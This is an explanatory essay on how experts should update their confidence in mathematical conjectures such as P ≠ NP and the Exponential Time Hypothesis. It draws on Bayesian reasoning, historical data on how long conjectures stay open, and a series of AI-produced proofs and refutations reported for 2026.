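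The mathematician Gil Kalai, who firmly believes P ≠ NP, imagined a world in which everyone believes P = NP because of the same theorems. Its theorists were delighted to learn that thousands of problems are equivalent, because a single algorithm would solve them all. They were delighted again to learn that even approximate solutions are NP-hard to find, because an algorithm for approximate solutions would be enough to prove P = NP. Kalai asked how anyone could convince these people that they were wrong. Part of the answer is that they should have expected someone to find an algorithm by now, or at least one that crosses a threshold beyond which approximation is NP-hard, and should have lost some confidence each time neither appeared.

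Aaronson's 2014 post also contained a version of the fence argument that proved to be wrong. It concerned 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in which all of a list of conditions like those above must hold. He and two colleagues had found an algorithm for a certain kind of game and, separately, a way to translate 3-SAT into such games. Together these solve 3-SAT in about 2ⁿ steps for n variables, no better than trying every possibility. If either the algorithm or the translation had been somewhat more efficient, the combination would have needed far fewer steps. Aaronson had seen many such coincidences and took them as strong evidence that 3-SAT needs cⁿ steps for some constant c above 1. That claim is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI refuted in October 2026.

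Lipton pointed out the gap in this reasoning in 2014, when he wrote that the evidence was really about exponential time and that P ≠ NP could be true even if satisfiability took only n^(log n) steps. The coincidences have survived. OpenAI's algorithm beats cⁿ so narrowly that a slightly weaker claim, such as that 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power n^0.99 steps, is still open and explains them just as well. Aaronson had attributed them to a claim that was slightly too strong. In defending P = NP, Gowers argues that the thresholds involve the same kind of mistake, and his argument has been harder to dismiss since October 2026.

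### From 97% to 95% to 96%

The refutation of ETH led Aaronson to cut his credence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. When Daniel Harlow later asked him about that conjecture, Aaronson raised his credence in P ≠ NP by one percentage point.

| | Credence | Odds | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either result | 97% | 32.3 to 1 | |
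| After the refutation of ETH | 95% | 19 to 1 | 0.59 |
| After the proof of VP ≠ VNP | 96% | 24 to 1 | 1.26 |

The changes look larger when measured as the chance he gave to P = NP, which rose by two-thirds, from 3% to 5%. He was also answering casually and in whole percentages. Rounding alone means the first factor could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.77, and the second from 1 to 1.6.

Whether two points was enough depends on how strongly he had believed ETH. If P = NP then ETH is false, so his 3% for P = NP lay entirely within the cases where ETH fails. The other 97% was divided between cases where ETH holds and cases where ETH fails but P ≠ NP anyway. The refutation removes the cases where ETH holds. To end at 95%, or 19 to 1, he needed 57 points left on P ≠ NP against the 3 on P = NP. He must therefore have given ETH 40%. Someone who had believed it more strongly should have moved further:

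| Earlier credence in ETH | Points left for P ≠ NP against P = NP | New credence in P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57 to 3 | 95% |
| 60% | 37 to 3 | 92.5% |
| 80% | 17 to 3 | 85% |
| 90% | 7 to 3 | 70% |

Aaronson may have had doubts about the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) by 2026, but a 40% credence in it is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2014, and Gasarch described the hypothesis as widely believed. Someone with 90% credence in ETH would have needed to start with 99.5% credence in P ≠ NP to still have 95% after learning that ETH is false.

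One defence of the smaller change is that the news was more specific than "ETH is false". OpenAI had found a particular algorithm, which was very weak. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Fortnow adds, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that it gives nothing new for other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. If P = NP, a search this powerful might have found a better algorithm. But for someone who began at 80% on ETH to end at 95% on P ≠ NP, the discovery of this weak algorithm would have to be more than three times as likely if ETH is false and P ≠ NP as it would be if P = NP. That seems hard to justify, especially if even the fastest polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems would have an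 enormous exponent in its running time.

The refutation also weakened one of the general reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes Gasarch wrote two years earlier on why people believed P ≠ NP, ETH and two conjectures about the speed of more ordinary algorithms. One reason he gave for all four was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. AI systems have since refuted all but P ≠ NP. Gasarch's further reason, which applied only to P ≠ NP, was that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP. But this is close to the argument from thousands of problems that Gowers found unconvincing.

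That autumn's surprises included faster algorithms, but also a problem that turned out to be harder than experts had thought. Aaronson reports that colleagues had often been extremely confident that multiplying two n × n matrices takes barely more than n² steps, but OpenAI proved in November that the true exponent is 9/4. The autumn's results therefore don't show that everything is easier than people think. Even so, a drop of two points looks too small for anyone who had been confident of ETH. A drop of about five to ten points would be easier to defend.

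The one-point rise is easier to justify. Take a grid of numbers with n rows and n columns, choose n entries with no two in the same row or column, and multiply them together. The permanent is the sum of these products over every choice. The determinant is the same sum with half the products subtracted instead of added. For the grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. A computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly, but the best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps.

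In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that such methods can compute efficiently, and VNP is a larger class in which the permanent is one of the hardest members. Anthropic proved that the number of steps needed grows at least roughly as fast as 2^((log n)^(4/3)), which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than 2ⁿ.

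This is an example of Pólya's rule about analogies. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result does not imply P ≠ NP, because methods limited to adding and multiplying may be much weaker than ordinary programs. For instance, testing random inputs quickly shows whether such a method ever gives an answer other than zero, but the corresponding question about logic circuits is NP-complete. He considers the theorem a major step but thinks it provides no technique for dealing with the full power of computation.

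VP ≠ VNP could also have been true if P = NP. Aaronson's Bayes factor of 1.26 implies that he thought the result about 79% as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. To arrive at that figure, he would only have to believe that if the experts were wrong about P versus NP, there was about a one-in-five chance they were also wrong about Valiant's conjecture.

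## How long conjectures stay open and what a long failure shows

Richard Karp's only argument for P ≠ NP was that every effort to find a fast algorithm had failed. How strong this argument is depends on how soon people would have found such an algorithm if one existed. Nobody can measure that for a single problem, but a few researchers have tried to estimate how long conjectures in general stay open.

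### Two datasets from Wikipedia

In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the waiting times for 18 solved problems to forecast in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. A reader objected that this sample leaves out every problem that is still open, which makes the typical wait look too short.

Hisano and Sornette, in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried again with Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures. They found exact dates for 144. By January 2012, mathematicians had proved or refuted 60 of these, and 84 were still open. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected its own set of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated it in 2020. Bergal's short report, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, gives the results.

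A survival curve shows what fraction of conjectures are still open at each age, counting from the year someone posed them. AI Impacts drew its curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Suppose mathematicians have settled two of five conjectures, after 10 and 40 years, and the other three are still open at ages 20, 60 and 100. Four of the five stayed open past age 10. By age 40, the 20-year-old conjecture has dropped out of the calculation, which leaves three, and two of those stayed open past 40. The curve at 40 years is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. It would be zero if the calculation included only the two solved conjectures.

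The slope of the curve gives the hazard rate, which is the chance that someone resolves a still-open problem in the next year. If this rate is a constant λ, the fraction still open after t years is e^(−λt), and half the problems are gone after 0.693/λ years. Bergal found that a curve of this kind with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, and rounded the figure to "about 100 years" in the summary. (The fit leaves out the last point, at 750 years, because the curve is zero there and the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero.)

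Hisano and Sornette also arrived at 100 years, but as the average wait rather than the half-life. That average corresponds to a hazard rate of 1% a year and a half-life of 69 years. AI Impacts' half-life corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year.

Hisano and Sornette used a different method because the number of new conjectures on the list had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population. Most conjectures are therefore young, and any young conjecture that has been solved must have been solved quickly. They simulated lists that grew at this rate and looked for the distribution of waiting times that best reproduced the real data. A constant 1% chance of being solved each year fit best, but three other types of distribution did almost as well. They concluded that there were too few data, and that conditions had changed too much over the centuries, for a meaningful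 answer.

They still gave 41% as their best guess of the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. They say the calculation allows for the growing number of mathematicians, but 41% is also the chance that a problem posed in 1971 is solved within 53 years at a constant 1% a year. If that is where the figure comes from, it is a mistake, because P versus NP had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. At that rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was about 11%.

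### Which conjectures get listed

The biggest problem with both datasets is that Wikipedia lists only notable conjectures. If someone proves a guess within a month, it usually appears in print as a theorem and never becomes a named conjecture. Hisano and Sornette found signs of this in their data, which seemed to be missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to prove. The hazard rate for an ordinary conjecture is probably much higher than 1% a year.

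This matters even for a problem as notable as P versus NP, because conjectures become notable partly by lasting. If a conjecture typically needs 30 years of failed attempts to get on the list, then the list will include few that were solved in their first 30 years, and the curve will make young problems look harder than they were. Bergal mentions a bias in the opposite direction for old problems, because people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it.

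If the hazard rate is constant, a conjecture that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week. Lipton and Regan (2019) pointed out in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* that this conflicts with a well-known rule of thumb. If you come across something at a random moment in its lifespan, there is a 75% chance that it will last at least another third of its current age. For an 87-year-old conjecture, that means a 75% chance of staying open at least 29 more years, which is also what a 1% annual hazard rate gives. For older conjectures, the rule gives a higher chance of staying open than the 1% rate does. A 150-year-old conjecture has a 75% chance of staying open at least another 50 years by the rule, but only 61% at 1% a year.

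I think the likeliest reconciliation is one that involves a mixture of problems.

Suppose half the conjectures on a list have a half-life of 10 years and the other half 100 years. Open conjectures on the list are at first solved at a rate of about 3.8% a year. After 50 years, nearly all the easier ones have been solved and the rate has fallen below 1%, although no problem has become harder. A reader of Lipton and Regan's post suggested another pattern, in which the chance of a solution jumps when a new tool arrives and then fades.

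### What a fruitless search shows

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) discusses how beliefs should change while you look for something that may not be there. In the version in Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, there is an 80% chance that a document is in one of a desk's eight drawers, and you open them one at a time. You can treat the other 20% as two extra drawers that you can't open. After n empty drawers, 10 − n remain, of which 8 − n are real, so the chance that the document is in the desk is (8 − n)/(10 − n). One empty drawer lowers it from 80% to 78%, and seven lower it to 33%. Meanwhile, the chance that the next drawer holds the document rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 3, because there are fewer places left.

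Mathematicians rarely know how many drawers there are, so a constant hazard rate is a more natural starting point. Let s be your credence that a problem is solvable, meaning that the thing people are looking for exists, whether it is an algorithm, a construction or a method of alignment. Suppose that if it exists, people find it with a half-life of h years. The chance of t years without success is then 2^(−t/h) if the problem is solvable, and 1 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule:

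belief after t years = s × 2^(−t/h) / (s × 2^(−t/h) + 1 − s)

In terms of odds, every half-life without success cuts the odds in half. Starting from s = 0.8, or 4 to 1, the formula gives:

| Half-life if solvable | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 30 years | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

Twenty years of failure are almost no evidence that a problem is unsolvable if solvable problems of its kind usually take a century, and a lot of evidence if they usually take a decade. Two people who agree about a problem's history can therefore disagree about how likely it is to be solvable.

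Someone who doesn't know the half-life can average over the possibilities. If 10 and 100 years seem equally likely at the start, 20 years of failure lower the credence from 0.8 to 0.69. Assuming the problem is solvable, the chance that the half-life is 100 years also rises from 50% to 78%. Each further year of failure is then weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable, because the person increasingly expects a solution to take a long time.

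### Years without an impossibility proof

The formula leaves something out. If a problem has no solution, somebody might prove that, and every year without such a proof is evidence that a solution exists. Suppose that people would find an impossibility proof with a half-life of k years if the problem were unsolvable. The odds after t years with neither a solution nor an impossibility proof are then:

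odds after t years = s/(1 − s) × 2^(t/k − t/h)

If h and k are equal, the failure to find a solution and the failure to find an impossibility proof cancel out, and the credence stays at s however long the problem remains open. With s = 0.8, t = 20 and h = 10, the credence falls to 0.50 if no impossibility proof can be found, but only to 0.67 if k = 20. If h = 20 and k = 10, so that impossibility proofs come faster than solutions, it rises to 0.89.

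This makes it hard to use the Wikipedia data here. Both datasets count proofs and refutations together, so their half-lives are for a resolution of either kind. If a half-life of 100 years applied equally whichever answer was correct, 20 years without a resolution would leave a credence of 0.80 unchanged, and the 0.78 in the table would be wrong. The credence should change only if there is some reason to think that one kind of answer is easier to find.

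There is such a reason for P versus NP, since ruling out every algorithm is generally much harder than finding one. Suppose someone in 1971 gave P = NP a 50% chance. They thought that if a fast algorithm existed, people would find it with a half-life of 20 years, and that if none existed, people would prove P ≠ NP with a half-life of 100 years. After 55 years with neither, their credence in P = NP should be about 18%. That is a substantial drop, but still far above the 4% that Aaronson's figure implies, so he must be relying on other evidence or different half-lives.

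### Effort matters more than years

A problem that nobody works on stays open even if it is easy. Economists build this into their models of research. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) describes the standard model, in which a project is either good or bad and investing in a good one has some chance of success. Each unit of investment without success is therefore evidence that the project is bad, but a year without investment isn't evidence either way.

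The same change works in the formula above if t stands for effort and h for the amount of effort that would solve half of all solvable problems of this kind. Effort is much harder to count than years. Hisano and Sornette used the world's population as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If that number grows by 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years, and the last 35 years of work on a very old problem contain about as much effort as all the years before. Counting mathematicians still overstates how much has been tried if they keep trying the same ideas, because the repeats test nothing new.

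Many open problems have also received very little effort. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right area might have got any one of these improvements with a few months' work. The age of those 23 problems was therefore poor evidence that they were hard.

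### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased AI model. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on about 9% of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

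*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted only 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. Full solutions therefore make up about 6% of the problems attempted. The paper also notes that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. Such a rate depends heavily on who picks the problems and how.

About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, and the rest were at various stages of checking. A person still has to confirm that each Lean statement matches the question mathematicians had asked, and Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day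 after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Of the 372 results, 78 (21%) were counterexamples. That percentage doesn't measure how often mathematicians had been wrong about their conjectures, because a counterexample need not contradict anything people believed. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result that Borsuk's conjecture, about cutting shapes into smaller pieces, fails in nine dimensions, but mathematicians had known since 1993 that it fails in some higher dimensions. A result that isn't a counterexample can also overturn a belief. The same list includes a method of multiplying whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps, which most experts had thought impossible.

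The 372 problems are also not a fair sample of the 4,000. An AI model may find counterexamples more easily than proofs, in which case false conjectures would be overrepresented among its successes. Counting the beliefs the release overturned would require knowing what experts thought of each problem beforehand, which nobody recorded for most of them.

The release is better evidence about speed. Leech and colleagues found that it included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year, people would need about 20 years to resolve 90 of 500 such problems. The comparison is rough because the ranking differs from Wikipedia's list, but no plausible correction would reduce 20 years to the few months, at most, that the model needed.

 

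The results included no Millennium Prize Problem (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026), but Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis about six weeks later. By then about half of all new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A hazard rate from before 2012 is no longer much use for predicting how long conjectures will stay open.

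A better estimate of the new rate would need a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget for each and a count of the failures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a test, with 68 significant problems posed by Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one within the budget.

### What a faster rate does to old failures

Past human failure becomes weaker evidence that a solution doesn't exist if AI systems suddenly start solving problems that people couldn't. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.8 that a solution exists, and assumes that researchers have a 50% chance of finding an existing solution in any 10 years. After two decades without a solution, their credence drops to 0.50. If AI systems then solve many similar problems that people had worked on for decades, this person has overestimated how quickly people find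 solutions that exist. If they now think human researchers would have needed closer to 100 years for a 50% chance, their credence should go back up to 0.78.

How far to go back depends on what the AI systems found. If they mostly solved problems that few people had seriously tried, a long failure on a heavily studied problem means nearly as much as before. It also matters whether they found what people were looking for or proved that it doesn't exist. OpenAI's release contains both faster algorithms and proofs that certain problems are hard, and only the algorithms show that people had missed something that exists.

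Each future year of failure, on the other hand, becomes stronger evidence that alignment is unsolvable. Someone whose credence in solvability is 0.78 after 20 years of human effort might think that, with AI, people would now find a solution with a half-life of two years if one exists. Four more years without one would then lower their credence to 0.47. If AI speeds up the search for impossibility proofs by as much, failure to find such a proof also becomes stronger evidence that alignment is solvable, and the two effects still cancel when the rates are equal.

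A single failed attempt by an AI model shows very little. If the model had a 10% chance of solving a solvable problem of this kind, its failure would lower a credence of 0.78 that the problem is solvable only to 0.76. A hundred runs of the same model would not be a hundred independent tests, because the model might miss the same idea every time.

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has weakened Karp's argument for P ≠ NP. If AI models keep failing to find a polynomial-time algorithm, that could eventually offset this, but models capable of such a result have existed for only a few months.

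## Confident beliefs that were proved and confident beliefs that were refuted

Karp argued from the fact that nobody has found a fast algorithm, but experts also give other kinds of argument for conjectures. Mathematicians have settled enough famous conjectures to show how reliable each kind of argument is. Some of these conjectures are claims about every number, polynomial or graph, so a single exception refutes them. Others are impossibility claims, meaning that no object, method or algorithm of a certain kind exists. An exception to an impossibility claim is often useful in itself, as a faster algorithm would be, so people may search for one for decades without caring about the conjecture.

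### Claims about every number, polynomial or graph

Most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge's proof, but it had eminent doubters. The hypothesis is that every zero of Riemann's function, apart from some trivial ones, lies on one vertical line. J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed it was false and that there was "no imaginable reason" for it to be true. He knew that tables of numbers can mislead. Every table of primes shows fewer primes up to x than a standard formula predicts, yet in 1914 he had proved that the count exceeds the prediction infinitely often. The smallest known x where this happens is near 10³¹⁶.

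In 2003 Aleksandar Ivić published a list of further reasons for doubt. One was that the function sometimes barely crosses zero before turning back. If it ever turned back slightly too soon, two zeros would be off the line. Another was a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied in 1936, which has a similar symmetry but does have zeros off its line. David Farmer replied in 2022 with a paper called *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis*. He compared Riemann's function with functions built from random matrices, whose zeros always lie on a circle. Those functions have near misses too, so a near miss is no sign that a zero is about to leave the line. (The Davenport–Heilbronn function is also a poor comparison, because it is not a product over the primes, as Riemann's is.)

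By then computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros, but Littlewood's experience with primes shows why that was not the best evidence. André Weil and Pierre Deligne had proved close analogues of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems, and the spacing of the zeros matched the random matrices very well. It is hard to see how one mistake could have produced all of this evidence. In autumn 2026 an AI system proved that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line. Nobody had previously improved on the obvious limit of 1/2. Aaronson reports that Alpöge's proof, which followed in November, covers a more general form of the hypothesis and is 17.4 million lines of Lean.

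Sendov's conjecture also turned out to be true. The conjecture is that if all of a polynomial's zeros lie within a circle of radius 1, then each zero is within distance 1 of a point where the polynomial's derivative is zero. Mathematicians had proved this for degrees up to 8, and Terence Tao had proved it for all sufficiently large degrees, without saying how large. These results left only a finite range of degrees in which the conjecture could fail, which is much better evidence than proofs for the same number of scattered degrees. *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026) recounts that Tao was explaining a full proof on his blog by 12 August 2026.

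The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was refuted for three or more variables in July 2026, leaving the two-variable case unsettled. It concerns n polynomials in n variables, which together turn one list of n numbers into another. The conjecture is that if the determinant of their partial derivatives is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can undo the transformation. Mathematicians had proved this for polynomials of degree 2 in any number of variables, and had checked two-variable cases up to degree 100. But in 1997 Arno van den Essen and other researchers refuted a stronger conjecture, due to Lawrence Markus and Hidehiko Yamabe, in three or more dimensions. Van den Essen published a paper that year called *To believe or not to believe*.

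There was a similar warning about the bunkbed conjecture. It concerns two identical copies of a network, stacked one above the other, with some points joined to their copies by vertical posts. Each of the other links is deleted at random with the same probability. Since the mid-1980s probabilists had conjectured that a point is at least as likely to stay connected to another point on its own level as to that point's copy on the other level. This seems obvious, because reaching the copy requires a change of level. Mathematicians had proved it for networks where every pair of points is linked, and had found no exception in small networks. In June 2024 Lawrence Hollom refuted a generalised version. That October Nikita Gladkov, Igor Pak and Aleksandr Zimin built on his work to find a counterexample with 7,222 points. In it, a connection to the copy on the other level is more likely, but the difference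 in probability starts with thousands of zeros after the decimal point, too small for any random simulation to detect.

In both cases a stronger claim had failed first, which under Pólya's rules should have lowered people's credence. The special cases mathematicians had checked were also the simplest ones, where the conjectures were least likely to fail.

### Impossibility claims before 2026

The quintic, the equation of degree 5, is the classic case in which people who believed something was impossible were proved right. In 1545 Gerolamo Cardano published formulas for solving equations of degree 3 and 4 using only arithmetic and roots, and for the next two centuries mathematicians looked for a similar formula for degree 5. In about 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange worked out why the known formulas work. Each relies on a helper equation, which has degree 2 for the cubic and 3 for the quartic. For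 the quintic, the same approach gives a helper equation of degree 6, which is worse than the original problem. By 1799 Carl Friedrich Gauss thought a formula was probably impossible, and that year Paolo Ruffini published a proof of this that had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel gave a complete proof in 1824, three years after he briefly believed he had found the formula.

Gauss had evidence besides two centuries of failed attempts, because Lagrange had shown why the methods for lower-degree equations fail at degree 5. The theorem rules out a formula made of arithmetic and roots that solves every quintic. Numerical methods can still find the solutions to any accuracy, and in 1858 Charles Hermite solved the general quintic exactly with a different kind of function.

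The French Academy of Sciences was also right in 1775, when it stopped examining attempts to square the circle with ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the construction impossible in 1882.

By 1960, Andrey Kolmogorov had conjectured that no method could multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n² steps, the number the method taught in schools takes. He reasoned that people had multiplied numbers for thousands of years and would have found a faster way if there were one. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, heard him discuss this at a seminar and within a week refuted the conjecture with a method that takes about n^1.585 steps. For thousand-digit numbers, this reduces a million steps to about 57,000, before allowing for overheads. In those thousands of years, people had apparently made little effort to find a faster method for very long numbers.

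For the travelling salesman problem in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, an algorithm from 1976 quickly finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (*Computational Complexity*, 2026), Gasarch recalls that some people thought 1.5 was the limit, partly because it is a "pretty number". In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan reduced the ratio to 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶. Nobody thinks the new ratio is the limit, and Klein guesses that the limit is 4/3.

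### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. He showed that points in a suitable square grid have slightly more than n such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit was about n^(4/3), which had not improved since 1984. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by finding arrangements, for arbitrarily large n, with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs for some fixed ε above 0.

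The evidence beforehand was mixed. Mathematicians had proved that the maximum is only about n log n for most other ways of measuring distance on a plane. But in 2005 Pavel Valtr had constructed a way of measuring distance that raises the maximum to about n^(4/3), so the conjecture could be true only because of something special about ordinary distance. People seem to have been confident largely because nobody had found a better arrangement than the grid.

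Few people may have tried to disprove the conjecture. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard says that belief in the conjecture probably limited human progress. The model used existing tools, though from a distant field. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, also in Scientific American, says that experts and students may spend less time on problems with a reputation for being hard. A long failure is weaker evidence than it looks if nearly everyone who failed was trying to prove the claim.

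The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, said his surprise at the unit distance result was "dampened slightly" when he learned that it was a disproof, which needs only a good construction. Gasarch thinks the distinction between proofs and disproofs can be overdone, because this disproof needed an infinite family of arrangements and so had to prove something for infinitely many n.

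### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its relatives

In October 2026, Anthropic refuted the two conjectures about ordinary algorithms in Gasarch's notes on Computational Complexity, which concern problems called 3SUM and APSP. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers from a list of n add up to zero. Sorting the list and then, for each number, searching inwards from both ends for the other two takes about n² steps. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers could shave small factors off these times but widely believed that nobody could lower the exponents. Anthropic lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps, even ignoring overheads.

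In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n yes-or-no variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, covers k-SAT, in which each condition can have k variables instead of three. It states that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in only 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

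Progress on 3-SAT had seemed to be approaching a limit. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), John D. Cook mentions a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. By 2011 the base had fallen to about 1.307, and it hardly moved after that. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident of SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it in the near future.

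OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October 2026. For every fixed k, its algorithm handles n variables and m conditions in at most 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, multiplied by a polynomial in n + m. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every c > 0. This refutes ETH and therefore SETH. The algorithm also counts the solutions. Anthropic published its own refutation a day later. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal version of Claude had found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one).

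In Computational Complexity, Fortnow lists what the new algorithm leaves unchanged. P ≠ NP is unaffected, since the new running time is still far above any polynomial. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps, and the best for choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total still take about 2^(n/2). Translating these problems into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. To get such savings for every problem in NP, someone would have to solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the power of n in the exponent shrinks to zero, and the new algorithm is far slower than that. The limits that researchers had derived from ETH for many other problems have lost their justification, but they could still be true.

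Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simplified proofs, and a month later Cook reported an "elementary" refutation. Experts could evidently understand and shorten the argument once they knew it existed. This suggests that people could have found it, and that their long failure to do so was weaker evidence for ETH than it had seemed.

### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform turns n measurements of a signal, such as a sound wave, into the strengths of n frequencies. Calculating the strengths one at a time takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n steps, and for six decades nobody found anything fundamentally faster.

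The pessimists had a theorem on their side. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that computing the Fourier transform of n numbers requires about n log n steps if the calculation uses only additions and multiplications by constants of limited size. But his proof depends only on how much the transform enlarges volumes. Multiplying each of n numbers by √n enlarges volumes by the same amount, so this would also take about n log n steps under his restriction, even though it takes only n steps without it. The theorem was therefore much weaker evidence about the Fourier transform than it appears.

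Aaronson reports that OpenAI published an algorithm on 6 October that beat the n log n limit by a minuscule amount, and proved on 24 November that the true number of steps, in the standard model of such calculations, is about n√(log n). For a million measurements, log₂ n is about 20 and √(log₂ n) is about 4.5, though this comparison ignores constant factors. People who expected the transform to need more than a constant multiple of n steps were right, and those who expected n log n were wrong.

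### An impossibility claim that held up

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which you colour points under conditions that each link two points. In each condition, the colour of one point determines the colour of the other. If every condition can be satisfied, the puzzle is easy, because you can try each colour for one point and follow the consequences. Khot conjectured that if some conditions may fail, then with enough colours it is NP-hard even to tell puzzles where 99% of the conditions can be satisfied from puzzles where at most 1% can.

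Belief in the conjecture followed the evidence fairly well. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for these puzzles that is much faster than exhaustive search, though still not polynomial, which was a reason to doubt the conjecture. Fortnow listed it in 2016 among the assumptions that nobody could be completely confident of. In January 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a version with about 50% in place of 99%. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) wrote that this proof had changed their view from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true". OpenAI published a Lean proof of the full conjecture in October 2026.

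Gasarch was much less accurate about the date. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he recalls that when asked in 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, in 2016 he expected one by 2026, and in 2026 he expected one by 2046. The last two forecasts were literally correct, but he admits that in January 2026 he was thinking it would take 10 to 20 years.

Khot's conjecture is also easier to prove than most impossibility claims, because it asserts only that the puzzles are NP-hard. To prove that, someone has to construct a translation from a known NP-complete problem to the puzzles. The conjecture would be true even if P = NP and the puzzles had a fast algorithm. ETH can't be proved this way, because proving it would also prove P ≠ NP.

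### Believing that something is possible

Optimists have made mistakes too. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. His wording assumed one existed, but in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists.

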